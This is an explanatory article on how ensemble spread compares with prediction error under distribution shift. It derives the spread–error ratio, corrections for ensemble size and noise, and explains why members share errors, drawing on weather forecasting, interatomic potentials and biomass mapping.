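# Overconfident ensembles under distribution shift: comparing spread with the spread that error implies

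## Ensembles, spread, error and distribution shift

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, that predict the same quantity. Weather services, materials scientists and machine-learning engineers use ensembles partly because an average of several predictions tends to be more accurate than a single one. They also use them because disagreement among the members seems to indicate how wrong the prediction may be. Anyone with enough observed outcomes can test this by measuring the errors, calculating how much disagreement errors of that size imply, and checking whether the members disagree that much.

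A small invented case shows how the two can come apart. Five models forecast tomorrow's noon temperature at one station and predict 18.00, 18.02, 18.05, 18.08 and 18.10 °C, all within a tenth of a degree of one another. The thermometer then reads 19.05 °C. The average of the five, 18.05 °C, is the ensemble mean, which normally serves as the ensemble's single prediction. The spread is the standard deviation of the members' predictions at one input. For $n$ members with predictions $x_i$ and mean $\bar{x}$,

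$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2},$$

which comes to about 0.04 °C here. The error is the difference between the ensemble mean and the truth, in this case one full degree, or about 24 times the spread. A reader who took the spread for an error bar would have expected a miss of a few hundredths of a degree.

Definitions of spread differ slightly. *Ensemble Forecasting* (Leutbecher and Palmer, 2007), a review of the technique in weather prediction, divides by $n$ where the formula above has $n-1$. This changes the spread by one per cent with fifty members and by twelve per cent with five. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Ensemble spread* is less precise, defining spread as the average difference between the individual forecasts and the ensemble mean. It adds that forecasters often use this number to predict the size of the error.

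One miss is weak evidence against a forecast, because even a sound forecast is sometimes unlucky. Leutbecher and Palmer point out that comparing spread with error in a single case means comparing the width of a distribution with one draw from it. The comparison therefore uses many inputs. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, and the spread over many inputs is the square root of the average variance. An ensemble is overconfident when its stated uncertainty is less than its errors warrant, and underconfident when it is more. Forecasters call overconfident ensembles underdispersed.

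Materials scientists sometimes describe the same distinction as one between precision and accuracy. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with a dartboard in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*. Darts are precise if they land close together and accurate if they land near the bullseye, and all four combinations can occur. The five temperature models are precise but inaccurate, like darts clustered near the edge of the board.

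### How the members come to differ

Five identical copies of a model would have no spread, so the members of an ensemble have to differ in some way. The choice of what to vary limits what the spread can reveal. If every member is trained on readings from the same faulty thermometer, varying how they learn will not expose the fault.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the deep ensemble, the most common way to build an ensemble in machine learning. A neural network starts with random internal numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them step by step to reduce the misfit to the training data. Many different settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and the starting point helps decide which of them training reaches. The members of a deep ensemble therefore share an architecture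 and train on the whole dataset, but each starts from its own random weights and takes the examples in its own random order. The recommended default is five members. The hope is that networks that agree on the training data will disagree on inputs where the data don't constrain their predictions.

A bootstrap ensemble varies the training data by giving each member $N$ examples drawn with replacement from the original $N$. The chance that a given example is drawn at least once is $1-(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches $1-1/e$, or about 0.632, as $N$ grows. Each member thus learns from only about 63% of the distinct examples. Deep networks typically improve with more data, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained every network on the full set. The bootstrap also assumes that the examples are independent. Kurniawan and colleagues, whose examples are arrangements of atoms, resample whole arrangements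 because the forces on the atoms within each one are correlated. Some dependence may remain, since successive frames of one simulation resemble each other.

Both methods require one full training run per member. Several others need less computation because they take all their members from a single run, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys them at length. One of these, dropout, was originally a way to reduce overfitting by switching off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step. If the random switching stays on at prediction time and the same input is run many times, each pass acts like a slightly different network. The engineer chooses the fraction, which directly affects the size of the spread, so a dropout ensemble's uncertainty depends partly on a setting unrelated to its errors.

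A snapshot ensemble consists of copies of one network saved at intervals during training. Kurniawan and colleagues wait until the training loss has levelled off, then save a copy every 100 epochs (passes through the data). The members all come from one training run and tend to stay closer together than networks trained from separate starting points.

Ensemble members can also share most of their parameters. In a multi-head ensemble, a large network called the trunk processes the input, and several small output layers called heads each make a prediction from the trunk's output. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines a five-head ensemble in which each member shares 89% of its parameters with all the others. Such an ensemble takes little more compute than a single model, but its members' predictions can differ only in how the heads use the trunk's output.

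Weather forecasters usually run one model many times from different starting conditions, because nobody knows the present state of the atmosphere exactly and small differences in it grow. Leutbecher and Palmer put the initial doubling time of such differences at about two days in the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. When they wrote, the centre ran an ensemble of 50 perturbed forecasts and one unperturbed forecast twice a day.

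Weather services have chosen perturbations in different ways. The Canadian service added random noise to the observations from which it estimated the starting state, to imitate real measurement error. The American centre long used "breeding", which adds a random disturbance, runs the model for 6 to 24 hours with and without it, shrinks the difference back to the size of a typical error in the starting state, and repeats until the fastest-growing disturbances dominate. The European centre computed directly which small disturbances would grow most over about two days. The American and European methods deliberately select fast-growing disturbances, whereas the Canadian method tries to sample errors as they actually occur. Some services also perturb the model's equations, because the model is imperfect too.

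### Noise in the outcome and ignorance of the model

Even if the five temperature models were perfect, they would still make some errors, because two days with the same measured inputs can differ by half a degree. The variance of this scatter, which no model could predict from the inputs, is called the noise variance, or aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. Ensemble spread is meant to estimate this second part, which more data can in principle reduce.

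Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between the two a modelling convention, since the same variability may fall on either side depending on the type of model and the inputs available. For example, a forecasting model that ignores cloud cover will treat the scatter caused by clouds as noise, but adding cloud cover as an input makes that scatter learnable.

Deep ensembles estimate both parts. Each network has two outputs for an input, a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, and treats the outcome $y$ as a draw from a bell curve with those values. Apart from a constant, training minimises

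$$\frac{\log \sigma_m^2}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu_m)^2}{2\sigma_m^2}.$$

Too low a variance makes the second term large for every error, while too high a variance increases the first term. For a fixed mean, the average loss over many similar inputs is lowest when $\sigma_m^2$ equals the average squared error.

To combine the members, imagine picking one at random and then drawing an outcome from its bell curve. The mean of that two-step draw is the ensemble mean $\mu_*$. Its variance is the average of $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$ minus $\mu_*^2$, which rearranges to

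$$\sigma_*^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\sigma_m^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2.$$

The first term is the average of the members' predicted noise variances. The second is the variance of their predicted means (with $n$ as the divisor), which is the squared spread.

The difference matters when reporting an error bar. Suppose each temperature model also predicts a noise variance of 0.25, a standard deviation of half a degree. The total standard deviation is then 0.501 °C, nearly all of it from noise, and the one-degree miss shrinks from 24 standard deviations to two, even though the members agree as closely as before. Any comparison of spread with error must therefore include noise in both or exclude it from both. The predicted noise variance can also be unreliable under distribution shift, because each network learned it from the training data.

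### Forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data people use it on. An ensemble can pass a test on held-out examples from the original dataset and still be overconfident in use, because that test involves no shift. Shifts come in several forms, which affect ensembles in different ways.

Corrupted inputs are the easiest kind of distribution shift to produce. Gillis and Trappenberg list CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C among the standard tests. Both degrade a well-known collection of labelled pictures in steps of increasing severity, for example with blur or added noise. This makes the pictures harder to classify without changing their correct labels.

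In other cases the inputs are clean but come from a different source than the training data. For example, a model trained to estimate bone density from scans at one hospital might be used at another with older patients and a different scanner. Every scan may look normal on its own, but the mix of cases has changed, and the relation between a scan's appearance and the true density may have changed too.

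The quantity to be predicted can also fall outside the range of the training data, as when a model trained to estimate age from photographs of people under sixty is given a photograph of a ninety-year-old. The same can happen in atomistic simulation. Kurniawan and colleagues study interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them with a small fraction of the computation that a quantum-mechanical calculation needs. Their training data include sheets of graphene, a single layer of carbon, stretched or compressed by up to 3%, and one of their tests goes up to 10%. Energy rises as the sheet departs from its natural size, so the targets tend to fall outside the training range along with the inputs.

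Some models create their own distribution shift by using their predictions as inputs. A learned simulator, for example, predicts a robot's next state from its present one, then predicts again from that result, for a hundred steps or more. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a companion study of the same robot simulator, notes that the input deep in such a run is the model's own earlier output, and that the spread at a single step does not describe the error already in that input. The engineer also has to decide what to feed back to the ensemble. If every member receives the ensemble mean, they all share one history however long the run is, but if each continues from its own prediction, their histories can diverge.

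The last form involves a search. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets it wrong. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues make theirs with the fast gradient sign method: compute how the loss, the measure of misfit, responds to each component of the input $x$, then move every component a small step $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it,

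$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell).$$

They use these inputs as extra training data to smooth the network's predictions. The same kind of shift can arise without an attacker. Whenever a program tries many candidates and keeps the one a model scores highest, it selects for both real quality and the model's mistakes. Because the model's own output guides the search, it can find inputs the model gets wrong, whereas blurred images or data from a new hospital may include such inputs only by chance.

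### Where the comparison comes from

Comparing spread with error comes from weather forecasting and builds on theoretical work on predictability by Thompson, Lorenz, Epstein and Leith between the late 1950s and the early 1970s. A common reference for the comparison is *The impact of ensemble forecasts on predictability* (Murphy, 1988), which describes eight 50-day winter experiments with a UK Meteorological Office model. Each experiment had seven forecasts from perturbed starting conditions and an eighth run, made in the same way, that served as the truth. Because the same model produced the forecasts and the truth, the model is perfect in this setup and the truth is effectively another ensemble member. Murphy mainly studied how much averaging improves a forecast, but he also observed that the spread can in principle indicate in advance how good the forecast will be.

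If the truth behaves like one more ensemble member, a given error implies a specific amount of spread, and a forecaster can check whether the ensemble has it. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) report in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* that forecasting centres often rely exclusively on this check to tune their ensembles and monitor their reliability.

Machine learning researchers adopted ensembles as uncertainty estimates because they are easier to implement and faster to train than the leading alternative, Bayesian neural networks, which maintain a probability distribution over the weights. An ensemble only requires repeating ordinary training several times. Image datasets give the correct label for each image but not how uncertain a model should be about it, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had to judge the uncertainties by how well they matched outcomes over many predictions.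 The simplest such check for numerical predictions is to compare the ensemble's spread with its error.

A weather service gets a good estimate of the truth within days of every forecast. But in atomistic simulation, as Kurniawan and colleagues explain, a reference calculation for a large system often requires too much computation to be feasible, so researchers use the spread as a substitute for the error they cannot measure.

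## How much spread a given error implies

In a well-calibrated ensemble, spread and error are close but not quite equal, because the mean of a few members only estimates the mean of a very large number of them. The exact relation follows from assuming that the truth behaves like one more member.

This assumption is called exchangeability, which means that swapping the truth with any member would leave their joint statistics unchanged. Suppose someone keeps years of records from the five temperature models and the thermometer in six unlabelled columns. If no analysis could show which column holds the thermometer readings, the six are exchangeable. For means, variances and covariances, Dirkson and Buehner reduce this to three conditions. The truth has the same long-run mean as each member and the same long-run variance, $v$. It also has the same covariance with each member, $c$, as the members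 have with one another.

Let $E[\cdot]$ stand for an average over very many inputs. The squared spread $s^2$ is half the average squared difference between two members, counting every pair. Each member has variance $v$ and each pair has covariance $c$, so

$$E[s^2]=\tfrac{1}{2}E[(x_i-x_j)^2]=\tfrac{1}{2}(v+v-2c)=v-c.$$

The expected squared error of the ensemble mean $\bar{x}$ is the variance of $\bar{x}$ plus the variance of the truth $y$, minus twice their covariance. The variance of $\bar{x}$ is $v/n+(n-1)c/n$, and its covariance with the truth is $c$. Therefore

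$$E[(\bar{x}-y)^2]=\frac{v}{n}+\frac{(n-1)c}{n}+v-2c=\frac{n+1}{n}(v-c)=\frac{n+1}{n}E[s^2].$$

The truth's deviation from the centre of the distribution contributes $v-c$ to the mean squared error, and estimating that centre from only $n$ members adds $(v-c)/n$. The implied spread is therefore the RMSE times $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$. That factor is 0.82 for two members, 0.91 for five and 0.99 for fifty.

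Murphy's 1988 article contains a version of this relation, though Dirkson and Buehner could not determine the assumptions behind it. Leutbecher and Palmer derive it for independent members. Independence is a strong assumption here, since all six temperature columns are high in July and low in January. Fortin and colleagues, in *Why Should Ensemble Spread Match the RMSE of the Ensemble Mean?* (2014), needed only exchangeability, which allows for this shared variation through the covariance $c$.

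Suppose a five-member ensemble has an RMSE of 1.0 and a spread of 0.1, in the same units. The implied spread is $1.0\times\sqrt{5/6}=0.91$, so the spread–error ratio, the actual spread divided by the implied spread, is 0.11. From the actual spread, the formula predicts a mean squared error of $\tfrac{6}{5}\times 0.1^2=0.012$, but the actual mean squared error is 1.0, about 83 times as large. If the errors are Gaussian, error bars of one predicted standard deviation, $\sqrt{0.012}=0.11$, on either side of the ensemble mean would capture about 9% of the true values instead of 68%.

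### What makes the ratio fall below one

Dirkson and Buehner also work out what happens when the members are exchangeable with one another but not with the truth. With subscripts $x$ for a member and $y$ for the truth, and $\mu$ for a long-run mean,

$$\frac{n+1}{n}E[s^2]-E[(\bar{x}-y)^2]=-(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2+(v_x-v_y)-2(c_{xx}-c_{xy}).$$

A negative total means the ensemble has too little spread for its error. A constant bias lowers the total, and so does a truth that varies more than the members. The last term lowers the total when members covary more with one another than with the truth. Because the terms can cancel, a ratio of one does not prove calibration.

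A constant bias lowers the ratio of spread to error even when the members' scatter is otherwise right. Suppose an ensemble's spread correctly predicts an RMSE of 0.4 °C apart from bias, but every model also reads 0.3 °C too low. The RMSE becomes $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.3^2}=0.5$ °C and the ratio drops to 0.8. Forecasters sometimes subtract the squared average error before making the comparison. They have to do this separately at each location, since a warm bias in one place would otherwise cancel a cold bias in another. The subtraction makes sense if users will also correct the bias. On shifted data they often can't, because they have no outcomes from which to estimate it, and the bias then belongs in the error that the spread should account for.

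### Averaging over inputs

The derivation uses squared quantities, so the variances have to be averaged before taking the square root. Fortin and colleagues warn against averaging the standard deviations themselves. If a perfectly calibrated ensemble has spreads of 0.1 and 0.7 °C on two days, the average spread is 0.4 °C, but the average variance is $(0.01+0.49)/2=0.25$, with a square root of 0.5 °C. Over many such days, the error matches 0.5 °C, apart from the small correction for $n$. Using 0.4 °C would give a ratio of spread to error of 0.8, a false shortfall of 20%.

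This mistake always makes the ensemble look more overconfident than it is, because an average of standard deviations can never exceed the square root of the average variance. The effect is slightly larger for small ensembles. Even if the underlying scatter were the same every day, the standard deviation of five Gaussian draws would vary from day to day and average about 6% below the true value, whereas the sample variance is unbiased.

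The same order applies across a map. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) averages the variances and the squared errors before taking roots, weighting each grid cell by its area because cells near the poles are smaller. A global average can hide regional differences. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) reports a ratio of about one for the European Centre's ensemble overall, but its maps of ten-day forecasts show that the ensemble was consistently underdispersed in the tropics.

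### Two corrections for ensemble size

For a perfect five-member ensemble, the raw spread divided by the raw RMSE is 0.91 instead of 1. Researchers correct for this in two ways, which give different results when the ensemble is not perfect. In both formulas below, $S$ is the square root of the average variance.

GenCast is a Google DeepMind model that generates each forecast by gradually refining random noise into a weather map, so different noise gives different members. Price and colleagues multiply its raw ratio by a constant:

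$$R_{\text{mult}}=\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}\,\frac{S}{\text{RMSE}}.$$

This is the actual spread divided by the implied spread. Kochkov and colleagues, whose model NeuralGCM combines a conventional physics solver with neural networks, instead correct the error:

$$R_{\text{sub}}=\sqrt{\frac{S^2}{\text{RMSE}^2-S^2/n}}.$$

The term $S^2/n$ is the part of the squared error that comes from averaging only $n$ members. Subtracting it gives an estimate of the squared error of an infinitely large ensemble's mean. This estimate is valid if the members are exchangeable with one another, whatever their relation to the truth.

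If the truth is exchangeable too, $S^2/\text{RMSE}^2=n/(n+1)$, and both formulas give exactly one. In the example with a spread of 0.1 and an RMSE of 1.0, multiplying gives 0.110 and subtracting gives 0.100. With fifty members the values would be 0.101 and 0.100, so the choice hardly matters for overconfident ensembles. It matters more for small ensembles with too much spread. With five members, a raw ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.64 by multiplication and 2.02 by subtraction, and subtraction gives no finite value once the raw ratio reaches $\sqrt{5}$.

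Dirkson and Buehner use the difference $\frac{n+1}{n}S^2-\text{RMSE}^2$ instead of a ratio. Its expected value does not depend on the number of members or the number of test cases. Ratios are more common in comparisons across variables, probably because a difference in squared degrees is hard to compare with one in squared metres per second.

### Noise in the outcome

A member of a conventional weather ensemble is one possible course of the weather, including gusts and showers that nobody could forecast in detail. It can reasonably stand in for the truth, so the derivation applies as written. Most neural networks that predict numbers instead produce an average outcome, without the scatter around it. Kochkov and colleagues note that the squared error of a single forecast is lowest when the forecast equals the average outcome given the available information, so a network that minimises squared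 error learns that average.

Five perfect networks of this kind would all give the same number. Their spread would be zero and their RMSE would equal the standard deviation of the noise. The spread–error ratio would be zero as well, even though the members have nothing left to learn. For such members, it is the average outcome, and not the outcome itself, that could be exchangeable with a member's prediction. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent of the members' errors, the relation becomes

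$$E[(\bar{x}-y)^2]=\frac{n+1}{n}E[s^2]+\sigma^2.$$

To test whether an ensemble is calibrated, an engineer can add the noise variance to the spread side or subtract it from the error side. Both ratios equal one for a calibrated ensemble, but the first measures the total error bar and the second measures only the epistemic part. Suppose five members have a spread of 0.3, an RMSE of 1.0 and a known noise standard deviation of 0.8. Adding the noise gives $\sqrt{(0.108+0.64)/1.0}=0.86$, so an error bar for the next observation would be about 14% too narrow. Subtracting it gives $\sqrt{0.108/(1.0-0.64)}=0.55$, so the members' disagreement is little more than half of what their error in predicting the average outcome implies. When noise dominates, the total error bar can look nearly right even though the epistemic part is badly wrong.

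Subtraction is also sensitive to the noise estimate. If the noise standard deviation in this example were 0.95 instead of 0.8, the ratio would be 1.05 and the shortfall would disappear. Repeated measurements of the same case, where possible, give the best estimate. If there is no estimate, all the noise stays in the error and can only lower the ratio, so the computed ratio is a lower bound on the true ratio for model ignorance. The problem hardly arises for interatomic potentials, because repeating a quantum-mechanical calculation for the same arrangement of atoms gives practically the same energy.

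Some ensembles fall between these two types. GraphCast is a neural weather model trained to minimise squared error, and its forecasts are blurry, like an average of many forecasts. Price and colleagues made an ensemble of it by perturbing the starting conditions, adding extra random disturbances to increase the spread. The ensemble was still consistently overconfident, while GenCast, which learns to produce realistic samples, usually had a ratio close to one. The missing variability in GraphCast's forecasts may be part of the reason, but the perturbations may also have been too small.

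Errors in the data treated as truth need similar care. When Dirkson and Buehner compare forecasts with observations, they subtract the variance of the observation error from the mean squared error. Weather researchers more often compare forecasts with an analysis, which is a weather service's best estimate of the state of the atmosphere. Price and colleagues point out that this favours ensembles with too little spread in the first hours of a forecast. At the start, an ensemble would score best if every member equalled the analysis, even though the true state of the atmosphere is uncertain.

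A study of forests shows how much difference the noise term can make. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes* (Young and Keshav, 2026) predicts the density of living plant matter above ground from satellite data. Its targets are estimates from GEDI, an orbiting NASA laser instrument that samples spots about 25 metres wide. For the Guaviare region of Colombia, Young and Keshav trained two deep ensembles of five networks each. One minimised squared error and used only the variance of its members' predictions as its uncertainty. The other added the noise variance that its networks predicted. The test areas were in the same region, separated from the training areas by a buffer, so the comparison involves little distribution shift.

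The two ensembles were almost equally accurate, with RMSEs of 0.212 and 0.204 on the study's logarithmic scale, but their standardised errors (error divided by the stated standard deviation) were very different. Standardised errors should have a standard deviation of 1, but it was 10.26 for the ensemble without a noise term and 1.76 for the ensemble with a noise term. Error bars based only on disagreement between members are therefore far too narrow for a new measurement. This doesn't mean that the spread understated model uncertainty tenfold, because the errors include noise and the spread doesn't. Young and Keshav also treat the GEDI estimates as exact, so the instrument's errors remain in the comparison.

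### Converting between measures

Studies report overconfidence using different measures. Some give the ratio of spread to error, and others give the rescaling factor (the number by which the spread must be multiplied), the mean absolute error, or the coverage (the fraction of true values inside a stated interval). If the errors are Gaussian with mean zero, and their true and stated scales are the same at every input, any one of these measures determines the others.

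Let $R$ be the spread–error ratio, and let the stated standard deviation be the spread times $\sqrt{(n+1)/n}$, with noise added where appropriate. The mean squared error is then $1/R^2$ times the value the ensemble predicts, and the rescaling factor is $1/R$. For Gaussian errors, the mean absolute error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80, times the standard deviation of the errors, and therefore $0.80/R$ times the stated standard deviation. An interval of $k$ stated standard deviations on either side has coverage $2\Phi(kR)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

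| Spread–error ratio | Squared error ÷ predicted | Rescaling factor | Mean absolute error ÷ stated s.d. | Coverage, ±1 s.d. | Coverage, ±2 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 95% | >99.9% |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 68% | 95% |
| 0.90 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 63% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.06 | 55% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 38% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 16 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 20% | 38% |
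| 0.11 | 83 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 9% | 17% |

The last row is the five-member example with an RMSE of 1.0 and a spread of 0.1, calculated from the unrounded ratio. The same ensemble can sound very different depending on which column an author reports. For example, a squared error four times too large is the same finding as a spread half as large as it should be.

Readers can also easily mistake the mean absolute error for the RMSE. An ensemble whose mean absolute error equals its stated standard deviation is overconfident. If its errors are Gaussian, its ratio of spread to RMSE is 0.80 and its one-standard-deviation intervals contain about 58% of outcomes.

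### When the measures disagree

Real errors often have heavy tails, meaning that very large misses are more common than under a Gaussian distribution. These misses affect measures that square the error much more than they affect coverage, which counts every miss once regardless of its size.

If 100 predictions each have a stated standard deviation of 1, and the error is 0.5 in 95 cases and 10 in the other five, the RMSE is 2.3. This gives a ratio of 0.44, which suggests that the spread should be more than doubled. The mean absolute error is 0.98, which gives a ratio of 0.82 after the Gaussian conversion. Coverage at one standard deviation is 95%, which in the table corresponds to an ensemble with twice the spread it needs. All three calculations are correct, but they disagree because most of the error bars are too wide and one in twenty is far too narrow.

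Young and Keshav's results have this pattern. The standardised errors of their ensemble with a noise term had a standard deviation of 1.76, which would imply about 43% coverage if the errors were Gaussian. Actual coverage was 71.4%, slightly above the target of 68.3%. Intervals of three standard deviations contained 96.5% of the values instead of 99.7%, so extreme misses were more than ten times as common as expected. For the ensemble without a noise term, the table's formula predicts coverage of about 8%, but the actual figure was 41.8%. The standard deviation of standardised errors and the coverage can also rank methods in opposite orders. A random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, had a smaller standard deviation than the networks without a noise term (6.96 against 10.26) but also lower coverage (19.1% against 41.8%).

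Heavy tails in standardised errors can also come from the denominator. If the error is 0.5 °C on both of the earlier days, with spreads of 0.1 and 0.7 °C, the RMSE and the root of the average variance are both 0.5 °C, so the raw ratio is exactly one. But the standardised errors are 5 and 0.71, and their root-mean-square is about 3.6. Dividing each error by its own spread shows that the ensemble was overconfident on the first day, which the ratio of averages cannot detect. In one of Young and Keshav's tests of boosted trees, which took their intervals from predicted quantiles, the standard deviation of the standardised errors averaged 153 over five runs, with coverage of 46%. A few intervals with almost no width can produce a standard deviation that large.

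A small ensemble shows the effect even when it is perfectly calibrated. If the truth and five members are independent Gaussian draws from the same distribution on each day, the error divided by the stated standard deviation follows Student's $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom. Its variance is 2 instead of 1, and its coverage at one standard deviation is 63%. The variance is 1.04 with fifty members and infinite with three. Anyone who standardises errors one input at a time should compare the result with the appropriate $t$ distribution, or pool the variances first.

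### How many test cases the ratio needs

*A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) emphasises that even perfectly reliable forecasts have errors of widely varying size at any given spread. An RMSE calculated from a few test cases can therefore be misleading. For $N$ independent Gaussian errors of constant scale, the RMSE has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{2N}$, which is 22% for ten cases, 10% for fifty and 5% for two hundred. With ten cases, a perfectly calibrated ensemble of known spread would have a measured ratio of spread to RMSE between 0.70 and 1.75 in 95% of experiments. With a hundred cases, the range narrows to between 0.88 and 1.16.

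Ten cases would be enough to detect the shortfall in spread in the five-member example, because the 95% interval for a measured ratio of 0.11 would run from about 0.06 to 0.16, well below 1. Distinguishing a ratio of 0.9 from 1 takes around two hundred cases, and more if the errors have heavy tails.

These numbers refer to independent cases, and a dataset may contain far fewer of those than its size suggests. Kochkov and colleagues tested on 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020, but forecasts made twelve hours apart cover much the same weather. If errors stayed closely related for five days, the 732 forecasts would count as roughly 73 independent ones. Frames from one simulation run and neighbouring patches of forest have the same problem.

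One remedy is to resample the data in blocks. Price and colleagues drew blocks of consecutive forecasts at random to build 10,000 alternative versions of their test year, then recalculated the score for each. They chose the average block length according to how long the dependence lasts. They used this method to compare models on other scores, but it works just as well for the spread–error ratio if each resample keeps every spread paired with its error.

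Young and Keshav repeated their experiment with ten random seeds. Each test set held roughly 14 map tiles and about 20,000 laser measurements. If the standardised errors had been independent and Gaussian, their standard deviation would have varied by about half a per cent between runs. It varied by 22% for the ensemble with a noise term and 24% for the one without. Coverage at one standard deviation varied by only two or three percentage points, because a few extreme misses barely affect it.

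## Why members can agree and be wrong together

When an ensemble's spread is too small for its error, its members are making much the same mistakes at the same inputs. To separate what they have in common from what they don't, write the error of member $i$ at one input as

$$e_i=x_i-y=b+d_i.$$

The shared error $b$ is the error that would remain after averaging infinitely many members built in the same way, and $d_i$ is member $i$'s deviation from that average. When one member's prediction is subtracted from another's, $b$ cancels, leaving $x_i-x_j=d_i-d_j$. Spread depends only on these differences, so it is the same whatever the value of $b$.

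Let $B$ be the average of $b^2$ over many inputs and $V$ the average of $d_i^2$. If the members differ only through independent random choices, such as their starting weights, their individual errors are uncorrelated and

$$E[s^2]=V,\qquad E[(\bar{x}-y)^2]=B+\frac{V}{n}.$$

Adding members shrinks $V/n$ but does not change $B$. Suppose each member alone has a mean squared error of 1, of which 0.8 is shared ($B = 0.8$). The ensemble's RMSE is then 0.917 with five members and 0.897 with fifty, and no number of members brings it below 0.894. Going from five members to fifty takes ten times as much training and lowers the RMSE by about two per cent, while the spread stays at 0.447.

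The five temperature models are a more extreme case. Their errors run from −1.05 to −0.95 °C, so each is within 0.05 °C of the mean error of −1.00 °C. This shared error accounts for 99.9% of their mean squared error.

Random noise in the outcome is also part of $b$, because every member is compared with the same thermometer reading. The previous section's correction for noise therefore applies here too.

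### The ratio as a correlation between errors

The shared fraction of a member's mean squared error is also a correlation between the errors of two members:

$$\rho=\frac{E[e_ie_j]}{E[e_i^2]}=\frac{B}{B+V}.$$

This correlation is uncentred, meaning that each member's average error is not subtracted first. Subtracting it, as an ordinary correlation does, would remove any bias that the members share. If every member predicts 1 °C too low on average, with independent scatter of 0.1 °C, the ordinary correlation between their errors is zero, while the uncentred one is 0.99.

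The spread–error ratio $R$ follows from the same two quantities. Its square is $\frac{n+1}{n}V$ divided by $B+V/n$. Dividing top and bottom by $B+V$ gives

$$R^2=\frac{(n+1)(1-\rho)}{1+(n-1)\rho},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho=\frac{n+1-R^2}{n+1+(n-1)R^2}.$$

For a large ensemble this approaches $1/(1+R^2)$.

| Spread–error ratio | Error correlation, 5 members | Error correlation, very many members |
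|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

We can check the formula against the five-member example from the previous section, which has an RMSE of 1.0 and a spread of 0.1. There $V=0.01$ and $B=1-0.01/5=0.998$, so $\rho=0.998/1.008=0.990$. The formula with $R^2=0.012$ gives $5.988/6.048$, which is the same number.

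In a calibrated ensemble of any size, the errors of any two members have a correlation of one half. The errors $x_i-y$ and $x_j-y$ are correlated because both contain $y$. If the members and truth are exchangeable, with variance $v$ and covariance $c$, the two errors have a covariance of $v-c$ and a mean square of $2(v-c)$ each. Uncorrelated errors would make the ensemble underconfident, with a ratio of $\sqrt{n+1}$, or 2.4 for five members, because they would largely cancel in the ensemble mean without narrowing the spread.

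The correlation is a poor number to report for highly overconfident ensembles, because a small change in it can correspond to a large change in the ratio. In a large ensemble, correlations of 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to ratios of 0.23 and 0.10.

### What repeated training leaves out

The members of a deep ensemble have the same data, architecture and training procedure, so they share any error that comes from these. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue for this reason that the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete.

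They illustrate the argument with an artificial dataset in which $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\text{noise},$$

where the noise has standard deviation $x^2$. Between 0 and 0.4 the curve goes through about seven and a half oscillations with little noise. Beyond 0.4 it declines smoothly and the noise grows. Fewer than one training input in five falls in the difficult part. A deep ensemble of small networks, held back by the regularisation that prevents overfitting, misses much of the detail on the left. All its members miss it in the same way, so their spread stays low exactly where the ensemble mean is badly off.

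The networks count the error from the missed detail as noise. They fit their predicted noise variance to their average squared error, whatever its source, so they learn the true noise variance plus the square of their own bias. On the left of the curve, this makes outcomes look inherently unpredictable when a better model could predict them almost exactly. The total error bar may be about right on familiar inputs, but an engineer who trusted the split between noise and model uncertainty would wrongly conclude that the error could not be reduced.

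Members also share the accidents of their training data. If the records include few cold mornings, every member learns from data with the same gap. To measure this effect, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 datasets from the curve and trained 10 networks on each. Predictions varied more across all 200 networks than across a ten-network ensemble trained on a single dataset. Bootstrap ensembles, which vary the data, also understated this variation in their experiments, since resampling can only reuse existing examples.

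Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much the missing data variation matters in practice for four classification tasks. They made ten randomly reweighted versions of each training set and trained ten networks on each version. For ImageNet, which is very large, they made four versions and trained four networks on each. This let them separate the disagreement caused by changing the data from the disagreement caused by random starting weights and data order. They measured disagreement as mutual information, which is how much knowing which network made a prediction would reduce uncertainty about the class.

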